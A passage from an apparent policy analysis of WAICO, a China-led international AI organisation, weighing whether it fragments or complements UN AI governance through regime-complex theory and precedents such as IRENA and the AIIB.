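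2. Member governments start to cite the guideline as an international consensus among 38 states.
3. Their diplomats propose the same wording at the UN, and reject a sentence on appeals because it goes beyond what those states have agreed.
4. Engineers at a standards body turn the UN wording into test criteria, so that a system can pass without any means of appeal.
5. Companies build products to that standard, and a ministry that wants an appeals function has to pay extra for it.

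The process cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Even then, a limited guideline would not by itself repeal a member's stronger domestic law, and a member with no law might gain some protection from rules on accuracy and security. The damage would come at the second and third steps, if governments treated the guideline as the upper limit on protection.

Thirty-eight states are about a fifth of the UN's membership, too few to win a vote in the General Assembly. But diplomats usually negotiate texts like the "common understandings" planned for May 2027 by consensus, which lets a group keep a sentence out by refusing to accept it. A single determined government can already do this, but WAICO would give it prepared wording and allies, making its refusal less embarrassing and harder to wear down.

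The EU's 27 members also agree a common position before they negotiate at the UN, which is ordinary diplomacy. Europeans can therefore hardly object to WAICO's members coordinating in advance, only to what they coordinate on.

The step into technical standards depends even less on WAICO. In November, the chair of the ITU study group that writes security standards said China was already the group's largest partner, according to China Economic Net's *European Experts Look to China for Stronger Cooperation on AI Governance* (2026). The article comes from Chinese state media, but the speaker runs the group. Chinese companies have had years to build that position by sending engineers and drafts. A WAICO guideline might add political weight to a Chinese draft, but other members of the study group could still oppose the draft.

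Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, doubts that WAICO's documents will matter much. She describes the organisation as a "container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and expects norms to spread through infrastructure and models instead. Chinese open models are cheap and permissively licensed, so a ministry may adopt one, along with its developers' decisions about safety and censorship, without reading any guidelines. If she is right, keeping WAICO's texts out of UN negotiations would do little to protect existing standards. A European government that wanted to compete would need to offer affordable alternatives.

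### Basu's evidence and his forecast

*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives a more detailed account of how China might use WAICO at the UN. Arindrajit Basu is a doctoral researcher at Leiden University who also advises the UN Development Programme on human rights. He published the essay in May, two months before governments signed the treaty, so his evidence concerns China's earlier diplomacy.

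Basu points to three things China did at or around the UN. In 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's resolution on AI capacity-building, which he reads as tying AI to development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also lead a Group of Friends on capacity-building that has about eighty participating countries and UN entities. In its 2025 action plan, China called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and cited the Global Digital Compact. Basu writes that the group tabled the resolution, but China and Zambia launched the group only in December 2024, five months after the resolution passed. This small error makes the campaign look more organised at the start than it was.

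He also describes a network of Chinese-backed centres that train people and build AI infrastructure, including one for the BRICS countries in Shanghai and one with Laos. Together, these facts are good evidence that China wants influence over AI at the UN and puts resources into getting it, but not that it wants to weaken the UN. Basu's remark that Beijing increasingly believes it can control the UN goes further than these facts support.

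He forecasts that China will probably use WAICO to "build a preliminary consensus on AI governance issues" and then coordinate positions at the UN. He also expects it to expand the network of centres. Basu says that WAICO will "likely complement" China's efforts at the UN, which is different from complementing the UN itself. An organisation could serve China's diplomacy well while making it harder for participants in the Global Dialogue to agree on anything that protects individuals.

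The forecast is plausible. WAICO's treaty lists promoting convergence with the UN process as one of its functions, and Blablová independently expects the organisation to give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions". But the Group of Friends is already larger than WAICO, so WAICO would add little in numbers. Its advantages would be a permanent staff, a budget and a procedure for adopting common texts.

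Basu himself thinks that, after a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on cyber security, developing countries are unlikely to adopt the two governments' vision wholesale. Many consider the state-centred approach but also value human rights safeguards. He added that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing proposed. That remark is out of date since the July signing, but his larger point still holds, because a government can want WAICO's training places without agreeing with China about free expression.

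The essay also explains why Europeans feel more exposed than they did a few years ago. At the start of 2026 the Trump administration left the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. It has also constrained State Department-funded groups that countered Chinese proposals in international negotiations. European governments now have to defend the same standards with less help.

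### The countries outside the older clubs

Defenders of WAICO can reply that governments also founded the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI outside the UN, and invited few developing countries. In 2024 Guterres's advisory body on AI found that the G7 countries had joined all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while 118 countries, most of them in the developing world, had joined none. Values tests do not explain the whole gap, because the seven included the G20's principles and the Bletchley summit, in which China took part. Still, a government among the 118 could reasonably ask why texts written without it should count as the international standard that WAICO must not weaken.

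European institutions can answer that their agreements are open to non-members. Brazil and Egypt both follow the OECD's AI principles, though few would call Egypt a democracy. Ghana, Senegal and the Philippines joined the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime years after European governments negotiated it.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is harder to join than this answer implies. Non-European states that helped to draft it, such as Japan, Mexico and Uruguay, can sign. Any other country outside the Council of Europe needs an invitation that every party agrees to, and it can be invited only after the convention enters into force, which had not happened by mid-2026. By contrast, WAICO can admit a state with two-thirds of the votes if its members fail to reach consensus.

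Signing a finished agreement also gives a country less influence than voting on its wording. A country that joins late can only accept the definitions and exceptions or stay out. Countries that join WAICO after its Council has adopted guidelines will face the same choice, but its founding members can still influence those guidelines. European governments could address much of this complaint by inviting more developing countries to help draft their next agreement. They would then have to decide whether to apply a values test before the first meeting or let acceptance of the agreement's terms serve as the test.

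It is also uncertain whether a values test keeps standards high. Georgia, a Council of Europe member, signed the AI convention on the day it opened in September 2024 and signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026. The United States signed the convention under Biden but soon lost interest in such agreements. A values test can screen applicants, but it cannot stop a member's government from changing its policy later. Expelling that member can solve the problem but harm its citizens. When the Council of Europe expelled Russia, the other members no longer had to bargain with it, but Russians lost the right to bring new abuses before the Strasbourg court.

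### Those who would rather engage

Some advocates of strong AI rules have urged governments to work with China's proposal. The best known is the scientific journal *Nature*, whose late 2025 editorial *China is leading the world on AI governance* says that setting up WAICO would be "in all countries' interests" and that governments should "get on board". It contrasts the plan with the approach of the United States, which had no national AI regulation and largely expected companies to police themselves. Digital Watch's *China pushes global leadership on AI governance* gives avoiding fragmented safety standards as the reason to engage. On this account, staying out would fragment AI governance.

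The *Nature* editorial described WAICO as a body to coordinate AI regulation. The treaty that followed gives it much weaker functions and no means of enforcement, which removes some of the hoped-for benefit. The argument about fragmentation still holds, because WAICO can adopt technical guidelines and non-members will have no vote on them.

European standards experts have already chosen to engage with China. In July 2026 Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the committee that writes technical standards to support the EU's AI Act, gave a keynote at the Shanghai conference where Xi announced WAICO's creation. CEN-CENELEC (2026), the European standards organisations behind the committee, described this as strengthening engagement with China. The keynote does not commit Europe to anything, but it does show that the experts closest to the AI Act see some value in talking to Chinese counterparts,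 at least about standards.

In China Daily's *Collaboration seen as key to shaping the future of AI* (2026), Charles Michel, a former president of the European Council, says that China and Europe both aim to build technological capacity and become more competitive. These are economic aims, on which European governments compete with each other as well as with China, and sharing them does not resolve the objection about rights. Safety is firmer common ground. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes human control of AI as part of China's vision for governance, and Blablová notes studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged more rigorous testing.

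Membership would also give Europeans some power over what WAICO adopts. If all 38 signatories ratified the treaty and the 27 EU states joined them, the Council would have 65 members. With everyone voting, a proposal would need 44 votes. The 38 could not reach that number alone, so the EU states could together block any guideline that left out human rights. But joining would require the existing members' approval, and it would lend WAICO the legitimacy that Caster wants to deny it. Observer status would have smaller drawbacks but would give the EU states no vote.

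## The case that many overlapping institutions are normal

Some scholars see WAICO as one more part of a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue. They reject the choice between fragmenting global AI governance and complementing the UN. Governments had divided AI governance among dozens of institutions long before China proposed WAICO, so there was no unified system for WAICO to fragment. These scholars care most about how well the institutions work together.

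A single organisation can also play several roles at once. Guey and colleagues consider WAICO as a competitor to the Western clubs, a complement to the UN and a place where developing countries coordinate their positions. They think the coordinating role fits its design best, and call WAICO "a caucus with an address". Such a caucus could support the UN's work on capacity-building while competing with the Council of Europe over human rights.

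### The field before WAICO

The most systematic evidence comes from *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg (2025). The paper compares more than a hundred international institutions by recording the same kinds of facts about each, according to Guey and colleagues. A related conference paper by Geith, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, describes a new dataset covering 2015 to 2024 and four dimensions for mapping the field: scale (the number of institutions), diversity (how much they differ in kind), density (how closely they overlap or connect) and hierarchy (whether some rank above others).

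Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg found that the field of AI governance has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe and has only a weak division of labour. Because no institution sits above the others, WAICO's independence from the UN is ordinary. The concentration in Europe gives governments elsewhere a reason to want an institution of their own.

The weak division of labour between institutions is a problem for people who defend having many of them. If many institutions do similar work, some of it is probably duplication, and another set of AI principles from Shanghai would add to that duplication. WAICO's platform for matching buyers with suppliers, however, would add something less common.

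The mapping is limited as evidence about WAICO because it ends before the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue or WAICO began work. Guey and colleagues also note that it covers how institutions relate to each other, not what they value. Even if overlapping institutions are normal, the mapping cannot show that they work well.

### What a central organisation would gain and lose

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of other fields. It defines centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade governance is highly centralised, while environmental governance is mostly decentralised. The paper weighs six considerations, and six years of AI diplomacy now provide a partial check on each.

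One argument for a central body is that it can influence governments and other institutions more than scattered bodies can. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. No AI institution has comparable influence, and nothing obliged WAICO's founders to fit their treaty around the UN's plans. But a central body's power can disappear quickly. In December 2019, the WTO's appeals court could no longer hear new cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges.

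Efficiency also favours centralisation, because governments that split a subject among several institutions pay for several secretariats and send people to several sets of meetings. Environmental diplomats have produced hundreds of agreements, a problem lawyers call "treaty congestion". Cihon and colleagues already saw the same problems in AI, and most developing countries are absent from the main initiatives outside the UN, which suggests the worry was justified. Still, dozens of UN entities run their own AI projects, so putting work inside one organisation does not by itself prevent duplication.

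Historically, smaller groups have reached agreement faster. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the 125 parties to the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The record on AI is more mixed. WAICO went from proposal to signature in just under a year, while the UN took more than 21 months between the Global Digital Compact and the first session of the Global Dialogue. But the Council of Europe's AI convention, which a fairly small group negotiated, was still not in force almost two years after it opened for signature. Treaties that need ratification are slow even in small groups, and WAICO has not yet completed ratification.

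Cihon and colleagues add that a central institution can be brittle. Companies that want to influence the rules need to lobby only one body, and if that body fails, no other body is already doing its work. A badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because governments would find it hard to replace. Nobody has tested this for AI, since no such body exists.

The argument that has held up best is that an international agreement can usually have many members or demanding rules, but rarely both. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations few so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States has since left, rejoined and left again, so the concession did not secure lasting American membership. In AI, the Global Dialogue drew most of the world's governments but cannot bind them, whereas the Council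 of Europe's binding convention has far fewer signatories. WAICO has open membership and no means of enforcement, which makes it more like the Global Dialogue.

Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever institution is most likely to give the answer one wants, and it can help or harm. When developing countries raised intellectual property at the UN's trade and development conference, richer countries moved the subject to the UN's intellectual property agency and then to the WTO, over the developing countries' protests. But campaigners against landmines got a ban by leaving a deadlocked forum and starting their own negotiations. Cihon and colleagues count creating a new venue as forum shopping, so China's decision to found WAICO qualifies. They also note that the United States led most of the successful cases, and WAICO will test whether China can do the same.

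A central body can keep its own rules consistent, but separate institutions sometimes coordinate without one. The WTO grew out of an earlier trade agreement and many regional and bilateral ones, although this took decades. The process was faster in AI. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, the United States vetoed it in the G7 in 2019, and negotiations moved to the OECD. The idea became the Global Partnership on AI, which its members later merged with the OECD's work.

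That merger is encouraging, but it joined two groups with many of the same members and similar values, so it is weak evidence about whether an organisation led by China and one led by the United States would coordinate. Even without such a rivalry, contradictions between environmental treaties can last a long time. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged companies to replace the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to correct this only in 2016 (Cihon and colleagues give 2015), almost three decades after the treaty.

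Cihon and colleagues thought that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, so citing their paper as a defence of fragmentation overstates its position. But they expected fragmentation to persist for the time being, and therefore proposed that the OECD or a UN coordinating board regularly check whether institutions' rules contradict each other, whether the institutions take steps to work together, and whether anyone is filling the gaps. The Scientific Panel still found little evidence on these questions in 2026, which suggests that nobody has done enough checking.

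### From describing a regime complex to defending one

In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and Guterres supported the idea. In a survey that year, cited by Natorski, Maas and Villalobos found 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Less than a year after the founders' proposal, Klein and Patrick (2024) wrote in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the search for a single institution had faded.

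They think a regime complex suits AI for three reasons. Governments need to work on several problems at once, such as understanding the science and limiting military uses, and no single institution is likely to be good at all of them. Governments can also choose different members for different problems. And they can start with voluntary agreements when they can't agree on a treaty, then revise them as the technology changes.

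Klein and Patrick expect the complex to perform at least four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits and protecting collective security. WAICO's training and matching platform fall mainly under sharing benefits. Its role in aligning rules would bring it into standard-setting, where the OECD, the Council of Europe and the ITU already work. Its civilian mandate keeps it out of much of collective security, where governments have probably agreed least.

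Klein and Patrick also admit two drawbacks. With nobody in charge, institutions can contradict each other, repeat each other's work or leave gaps, and governments become harder to hold to account. Dissatisfied states can also found rival bodies that undermine existing ones, which Klein and Patrick think is especially common between adversaries like the United States and China. They recommend negotiating shared principles early and including rivals where possible, as Britain did when it invited China to the Bletchley summit. They treat the governance of cyberspace, where the major powers disagree deeply, as a warning.

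Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) similarly consider strengthening the weak set of existing institutions both the most desirable and the most realistic path. *Network architecture for global AI policy*, from Brookings, another American think tank, calls attempts to consolidate AI governance premature, because governments need to adapt quickly and draw on many kinds of expertise. These arguments support letting several institutions exist, but they do not show that adding another improves governance. A government deciding whether to join WAICO would need to know whether it does.

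The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, also published in World Politics Review, goes furthest. It describes 2025 as the year when the debate moved from hopes of global coherence to the reality of incompatible rules in the EU, China, American states and dozens of other places. It predicts that AI governance will develop where organisations use the technology, such as in banks' credit decisions and in laboratories that develop diagnostics. It also predicts that companies that learn to work under many sets of rules will shape AI's future.

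The article is mostly about differences between national laws, so it supports WAICO less than its title suggests. Two countries can have incompatible laws and still belong to the same organisation. Its advice also suits companies better than governments. A large bank can hire lawyers for each market, and can even benefit if smaller competitors cannot, but this does not help a customer denied a loan by a faulty system.

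### Why states join several groupings

Most governments with an active AI policy already belong to more than one grouping. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers places such as Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Fourteen of the twenty belong to the Global Partnership on AI and sixteen to the Friends of the Hiroshima Process, a group that supports the G7's initiative, so at least ten belong to both. The sample is not typical of the world, because the researchers considered participation in international AI governance when they checked their selection.

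Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. For Kazakhstan, the two memberships serve different needs. It exports minerals that Pax Silica's members want, and it needs the training and software that WAICO promises. It also shares long borders with China and Russia, which both signed the WAICO agreement. Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, an opinion article in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, argues more generally that the two groups recruit from different levels of one supply chain, and that states try to manage their dependence on others without choosing a side.

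Singapore gains influence in another way, by taking part in several groups. It was among the first signatories of Pax Silica and the first members of the network of AI safety institutes, and it is active in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. It has been working with Japan to compare ASEAN's approach to advanced AI with the G7's. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a study of South Korea, Singapore and India, describes three strategies of such "swing states": delaying a commitment, aligning selectively and mediating between different sets of norms. Singapore's work with Japan looks like mediation, and understanding both approaches makes it useful to ASEAN and the G7.

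A government that belongs to several groupings also has others to rely on if one loses its funding or its main sponsor's interest. It can compare offers too, for example by asking a Chinese supplier to match an American supplier's terms.

Regional groups add further layers of governance. *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, reports that regional forums representing 62% of the world's economy take flexible approaches to AI safety, adapted to local needs. The percentage measures the size of the members' economies, not how well the approaches work.

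All these benefits depend on governments being free to belong to more than one group, a freedom the State Department's draft letter threatened.

### Minimum viable interoperability

Institutions that stay separate need some way to understand each other's work. On the second day of the Global Dialogue, Costa Rica's minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, proposed a modest version of this, a common way to prove that people are applying AI principles. "The world does not need more AI principles," she said, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

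She called her proposal "minimal viable interoperability", which others have turned into "minimum". The name borrows from software, where a minimum viable product is the simplest version that people can use. She wanted governments to make progress on five elements before the Dialogue meets again in 2027. Suppose hospitals in Costa Rica and Kenya buy the same AI system for deciding which emergency patients to treat first:

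| Element | What it would mean for the hospital system |
|---|---|
| Shared terminology | Both regulators mean the same thing by "serious incident" |
| Comparable risk classifications | Kenya can tell which of its own classes matches Costa Rica's "high risk", even if its rules for that class differ |
| Consistent documentation | The developer describes the system's training data and known weaknesses once, in a form both regulators accept |
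| Interoperable incident reporting | When the system overlooks a heart attack in San José, officials in Nairobi can find the report and check their own hospitals |
| Multilingual evaluation | Testers check the system in Spanish and Swahili as well as English |

The two countries could still adopt different laws, so Kenya could ban the system while Costa Rica allowed it. Bogantes also wanted governments to work towards recognising each other's tests, audits and certificates, so that a developer would not have to repeat them in every market. This is harder, because a regulator would have to trust a foreign laboratory as well as understand its paperwork.

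Yoichi Iida, a Japanese government adviser, gave the same session evidence on whether this is practical. He said that a comparison of the G7's Hiroshima framework with ASEAN's had found some gaps but many more similarities. Most of the gaps reflected social or cultural differences. The result is encouraging, though both texts are voluntary and general, which makes agreement easier to find.

Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, was more cautious. Infosys had tried to use AI to match different sets of rules and found that rules using the same words required different things. In his example, "transparency" in an ISO standard means that a developer can explain how a model works, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. A shared vocabulary would therefore not be enough. Specialists would have to compare the rules requirement by requirement, which is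 slow.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends the proposal as a set of technical measures that governments can build even when relations between the major powers are bad. It would be part of a "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which the UN would connect existing initiatives without ranking above them. Chatham House concedes that this could not bind the United States or China, or compete with WAICO and Pax Silica, and that clumsy handling could fragment the field further. It expects most of the benefit to go to other countries.

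WAICO's treaty lists interoperability among its functions, so its Council could adopt the same terms and incident report forms as countries outside the organisation. This would require little of China and would be better evidence that WAICO complements the UN than another pledge to respect its Charter. If WAICO introduced incompatible forms, a hospital regulator that belonged to both systems would have to report each failure twice.

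### Who benefits from many institutions

A field with many institutions favours governments with enough staff to follow them all. If following one institution properly takes an official 40 working days a year, including preparation and travel, a ministry with a single AI official who works 220 days can follow five. One with thirty such officials can follow 165, more than enough to cover a list of a hundred or so. These figures are invented, but the small ministry will clearly have to ignore most of the institutions where other governments discuss rules that may affect it.

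Larger states that lose an argument in one institution can also move the subject to another, where a small delegation may not be able to follow. Cihon and colleagues found that success at this usually depends on power, but weaker states sometimes manage it too. Washington and Beijing can use the freedom to choose among institutions much more fully than Lesotho can, although defenders of plurality say every country has it.

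Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned at the July session that fragmentation can leave low-capacity states to choose between adopting a dominant framework that does not fit their circumstances and risking exclusion from trade and investment. WAICO might help these states by training officials and giving each member a vote, but it would also give them another annual meeting to attend, contribution to pay and set of documents to read.

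Costa Rica, a country of about five million people, is a partial counterexample. It co-facilitated the resolution that created the Global Dialogue, according to the UN Development Coordination Office's *What AI Could Mean for Learning, Farming, Healthcare and Jobs*, and its minister then co-chaired a session there. A small state can have real influence if it concentrates on one forum. But Costa Rica had this influence in an institution open to every UN member, which is an argument for having at least one such forum among the many.

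### Risks that need one rule

Having many overlapping institutions works best when countries can safely follow different rules. If Brazil requires a human to review every welfare decision that an AI system makes and India does not, each can learn from the other's results, and a mistake mostly hurts the country that made it. Different rules work less well for a model that can help someone design a dangerous virus. If 190 countries require developers to block such help and three do not, a developer can release the model from one of the three and people everywhere can use it. Gill's list of the harms of fragmentation starts with this kind of move to places with weaker oversight.

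Interoperability does not solve the problem, because comparable risk classes would show officials that the three countries had weaker rules but would not make those countries change them. More institutions could make the problem worse if each of the three cited a different guideline that permitted what it was doing.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) distinguishes commercial from strategic AI. For commercial uses, standards bodies, the EU's AI Act and company ethics boards resemble a regime complex. But strategic development takes place within security structures with incompatible aims, such as American chip controls and Chinese efforts at self-sufficiency. The distinction is useful but too neat, because the same model can answer customers' questions and help plan a cyberattack.

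A central organisation would not necessarily do better. Cihon and colleagues warn that the underlying problem may be geopolitical, in which case a new structure adds complexity without changing what powerful states want. The United States rejects any central authority over AI, and a global body without American participation could not set rules for many of the most capable models. For now, a rule on training such models may need the agreement of fewer countries than a universal treaty would. The United States and China have most of the computing power that such training needs, so an agreement between them would cover most of it. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, however, the two governments can no longer control it by themselves.

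The harm done by overlapping institutions may depend mostly on what governments are trying to achieve with the overlap. *The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025) argues that the effects vary with actors' reasons for turning an overlap into an open conflict over which norms should prevail. Engineers can probably settle a disagreement between WAICO and the ITU over how to test a chatbot in Swahili, but they cannot settle one in which a government uses WAICO's wording to avoid a duty to explain decisions to its citizens, because the government already understands how the two texts differ and prefers the weaker one.

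## When new bodies have split a field and when they have not

Governments were founding new institutions beside old ones long before AI. Energy, development lending, vaccines and the ownership of plant genes each provide a case old enough to judge. In development lending, the new institution was lending alongside the old one within six months. In the ownership of plant genes, governments are still trying to resolve the contradictions three decades later.

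### Degrees of fragmentation

Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, assume that every field is fragmented to some degree and ask how badly. They distinguish three types of fragmentation by how closely a field's institutions are linked, whether their core norms conflict, and whether the main governments and other actors support the same institutions.

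| | Synergistic | Cooperative | Conflictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | One core institution, with the others closely tied to it | A core institution, with the others loosely tied to it | Separate institutions with little connection |
| Core norms | Integrated | Not in conflict | In conflict |
| Main actors | All support the same institutions | Some stay outside the core institution but cooperate with it | Support different institutions |

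The ozone treaties are their example of synergistic fragmentation. Governments amended the 1987 Montreal Protocol several times to cover more chemicals. Some countries were slow to accept the amendments, but all of them worked under the same protocol and parent convention. Climate policy in 2009 was an example of mostly cooperative fragmentation. The United States belonged to the UN's 1992 climate convention but not to the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits under it. Plant genetic resources are their example of conflictive fragmentation.

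A field can have features of all three types and can move from one to another. In climate policy, Biermann and colleagues saw signs of conflict in the Asia-Pacific Partnership, a US-backed group founded in 2005 that departed from the UN's distinction between the duties of rich and poor countries. The partnership closed in 2011 and the UN process continued, so a challenge to a UN institution can fade even when a powerful state backs it.

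Biermann and colleagues conclude that conflictive fragmentation does more harm than good, while cooperative fragmentation has both benefits and drawbacks. They base this judgment mainly on other scholars' arguments and economic models of climate policy rather than on measurement. They also warn that a quick agreement among a few countries can cause problems later. Wealthy countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol quickly, but two years later only ten developing countries had ratified it. China and India agreed to join only after substantial changes to its basic structure.

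### Moving to another institution or founding a rival

The typology describes how divided a field is, but not how it became divided. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes one common way this happens. A coalition that is unhappy with an existing institution and cannot change it from within uses another multilateral institution to challenge the first one's rules, practices or mission. The coalition accepts that governments should cooperate through institutions and objects only to how the existing institution does it.

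The challenge can take two forms. In regime shifting, the coalition moves the issue to an existing institution, as richer countries did when they took intellectual property to the world trade negotiations. In competitive regime creation, the coalition founds a new institution. Guey and colleagues applied this second label to WAICO.

A dissatisfied coalition needs a realistic alternative before it can challenge an institution, and the institution can still prevent a break by reforming. Morse and Keohane think reform usually fails because the institution's defenders do not believe the coalition's threat to leave, or because a government or the institution's own staff can block the change.

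Some challenges to an institution improve it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council greatly expanded a list of people whose assets every member state had to freeze because of suspected links to al-Qaida. They had almost no way to contest being listed. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European regulation that applied the list to a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi. The Security Council then appointed an ombudsperson to review such cases, and in 2011 it made it much harder to overrule her when she recommended removing a name. By 2013, 26 people had come off the list through her office, and only three requests had failed.

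Morse and Keohane's concept therefore helps identify a challenge but not predict whether it will do harm. Their definition covers any new institution whose rules or practices conflict with those of an existing one or significantly modify them, so it includes both sabotage and useful correction. They say the outcome of a challenge is open and that they have not tested their ideas about when challenges occur.

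Faude and Fuss (2020), in *Coordination or conflict?*, do offer a prediction, which depends on the founders' grievance:

- Founders who object to an institution's substantive rules want different policies, so the old and new institutions' supporters will come into conflict.
- Founders who object to how an institution takes decisions want more influence. They have no quarrel with its policies, so the two institutions can coordinate.
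- Founders who think that existing institutions cannot handle a problem want to fill a gap, which also leads to coordination.

The prediction of conflict is nearly true by definition. If some governments create an institution to change a rule that others have just defended, the two groups already disagree. The claim that a struggle over votes leads to coordination is more informative, because it could easily have been wrong.

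### Renewable energy: IRENA and the IEA

Wealthy oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974 in response to the first oil shock. In 2009 Germany, with support from Denmark and Spain, led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). All three were founding members of the IEA, which already worked on renewable energy. Van de Graaf, in *Fragmentation in Global Energy Governance*, asks why they paid for a second organisation when they could have strengthened the first.

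He argues that politicians and campaigners in the three countries believed fossil-fuel and nuclear interests had captured the IEA. The agency's low forecasts for wind power helped them make that case. In 1998 it predicted that the world would have 47.7 gigawatts of wind power by 2020, but the world reached that level in 2004. In 2002 it raised the prediction to 104 gigawatts, which the world passed by the summer of 2008. The three governments also had commercial reasons, since seven of the ten largest wind turbine makers were based in their countries.

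Hermann Scheer, a German member of parliament, had campaigned for such an agency since 1990 and got it into his government's coalition agreement in 2002. The IEA's managers resisted. Opponents feared that the agency would duplicate existing work and give biased advice. The United States saw no need for another organisation, and Claude Mandil, a former head of the IEA, argued that an agency devoted to one kind of energy would become a lobbyist for it.

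Germany first sought agreement from all countries to create IRENA, but the declaration that 154 countries adopted at a conference in Bonn in 2004 did not mention the proposed agency. From 2007 Germany approached governments one by one, and 75 of them signed IRENA's treaty in January 2009. Many of the largest economies did not sign then, including the United States, China, Japan and Britain.

Most of the doubters then changed their minds. By March 2013, 160 states had signed, including 26 of the IEA's 28 members. Van de Graaf found that some governments joined to gain a say in an organisation that was going ahead anyway. For the Obama administration, membership was also an easy way to signal a change from its predecessor. In January 2012, the heads of the two agencies signed a partnership agreement covering areas including data collection.

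The IEA may also have responded to the prospect of competition. In September 2008, four months before governments founded IRENA, it upgraded its renewable energy unit to a division with nine analysts. Van de Graaf is rightly cautious about claiming a causal link.

Faude and Fuss count IRENA as a case of conflict, while Van de Graaf saw it moving towards cooperation. These accounts partly describe different things. Supporters of the two agencies disagreed about energy policy when IRENA began, but the agencies could still share data three years later.

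The conflict stayed mild mainly because neither agency could force its views on anyone. A government could read an optimistic forecast from one and a cautious one from the other without breaking any rule. IRENA's open membership also helped, because its opponents could join and influence it. Members can also leave, and in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw.

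### Development lending: the AIIB and the World Bank

China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013, and it opened in Beijing in January 2016. Like the World Bank, it lends for projects such as roads, power lines and water systems. According to Faude and Fuss, its founders were dissatisfied that Western governments were reluctant to share influence in the World Bank. A 2010 reform had raised China's share of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm to only 4.4%, less than a third of the American share.

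American officials urged their allies not to join the new China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Critics feared it would draw borrowers away from existing lenders with weaker environmental and social standards, and that China would use its loans to reward friendly governments. In March 2015 Britain announced it would join anyway, and Germany, France and Italy soon followed.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) began with 57 founding members and now has about 110 approved members. The United States and Japan have not joined. But the AIIB accepts only countries that already belong to the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank, an older regional lender, so its members have a stake in at least one of the banks it was expected to threaten.

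In April 2016, three months after the AIIB opened, it signed an agreement with the World Bank on financing projects together. The World Bank would prepare and supervise the joint projects under its own rules on purchasing and on environmental and social protection. In June the AIIB approved its first four loans, worth $509 million, and made three of them jointly with older banks:

| Project | AIIB loan | Partner |
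|---|---|---|
| Improving slums in Indonesia | $216.5 million | World Bank |
| A motorway in Pakistan | $100 million | Asian Development Bank |
| A road in Tajikistan | $27.5 million | European Bank for Reconstruction and Development |
| Electricity distribution in Bangladesh | $165 million | None |

The three joint loans came to $344 million, or 68% of the total. The AIIB cooperated partly out of need, because a new bank with few staff could lend sooner if others had already prepared the projects. But the cooperation continued after the AIIB had grown. In 2023 it agreed to guarantee up to $1 billion of the World Bank's loans to governments.

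This fits Faude and Fuss's prediction. China wanted more power over development lending but largely accepted how the World Bank assessed projects such as roads. It gained that power at the AIIB, where it holds about 26% of the votes and can block the most important decisions alone because they need 75%. Cooperation between the two banks is therefore little evidence of who controls the new one. In 2023 Canada suspended its dealings with the AIIB after the bank's Canadian head of communications resigned, saying that Communist Party members dominated it. The bank denied this.

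The AIIB looks unusual in light of research on a larger set of organisations. Clark (2021) found in *Pool or Duel?* that international organisations are more likely to pool money and expertise when their leading members are geopolitically aligned. Clark's interviews suggest this is because staff, who often negotiate these arrangements with little supervision, design them to suit the members that matter most. The United States leads the World Bank and China leads the AIIB, so on this account we would expect the two banks to cooperate less than most.

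Clark returned to the case in *Will Cooperation Between the World Bank and China Last?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) and again concluded that the interests of powerful members largely determine whether organisations cooperate or compete. Both explanations can be right, since shared lending rules made cooperation between the banks easy and the United States tolerated it. If Washington stopped tolerating it, the shared rules might not be enough to sustain it.

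### Vaccines: Gavi and the WHO

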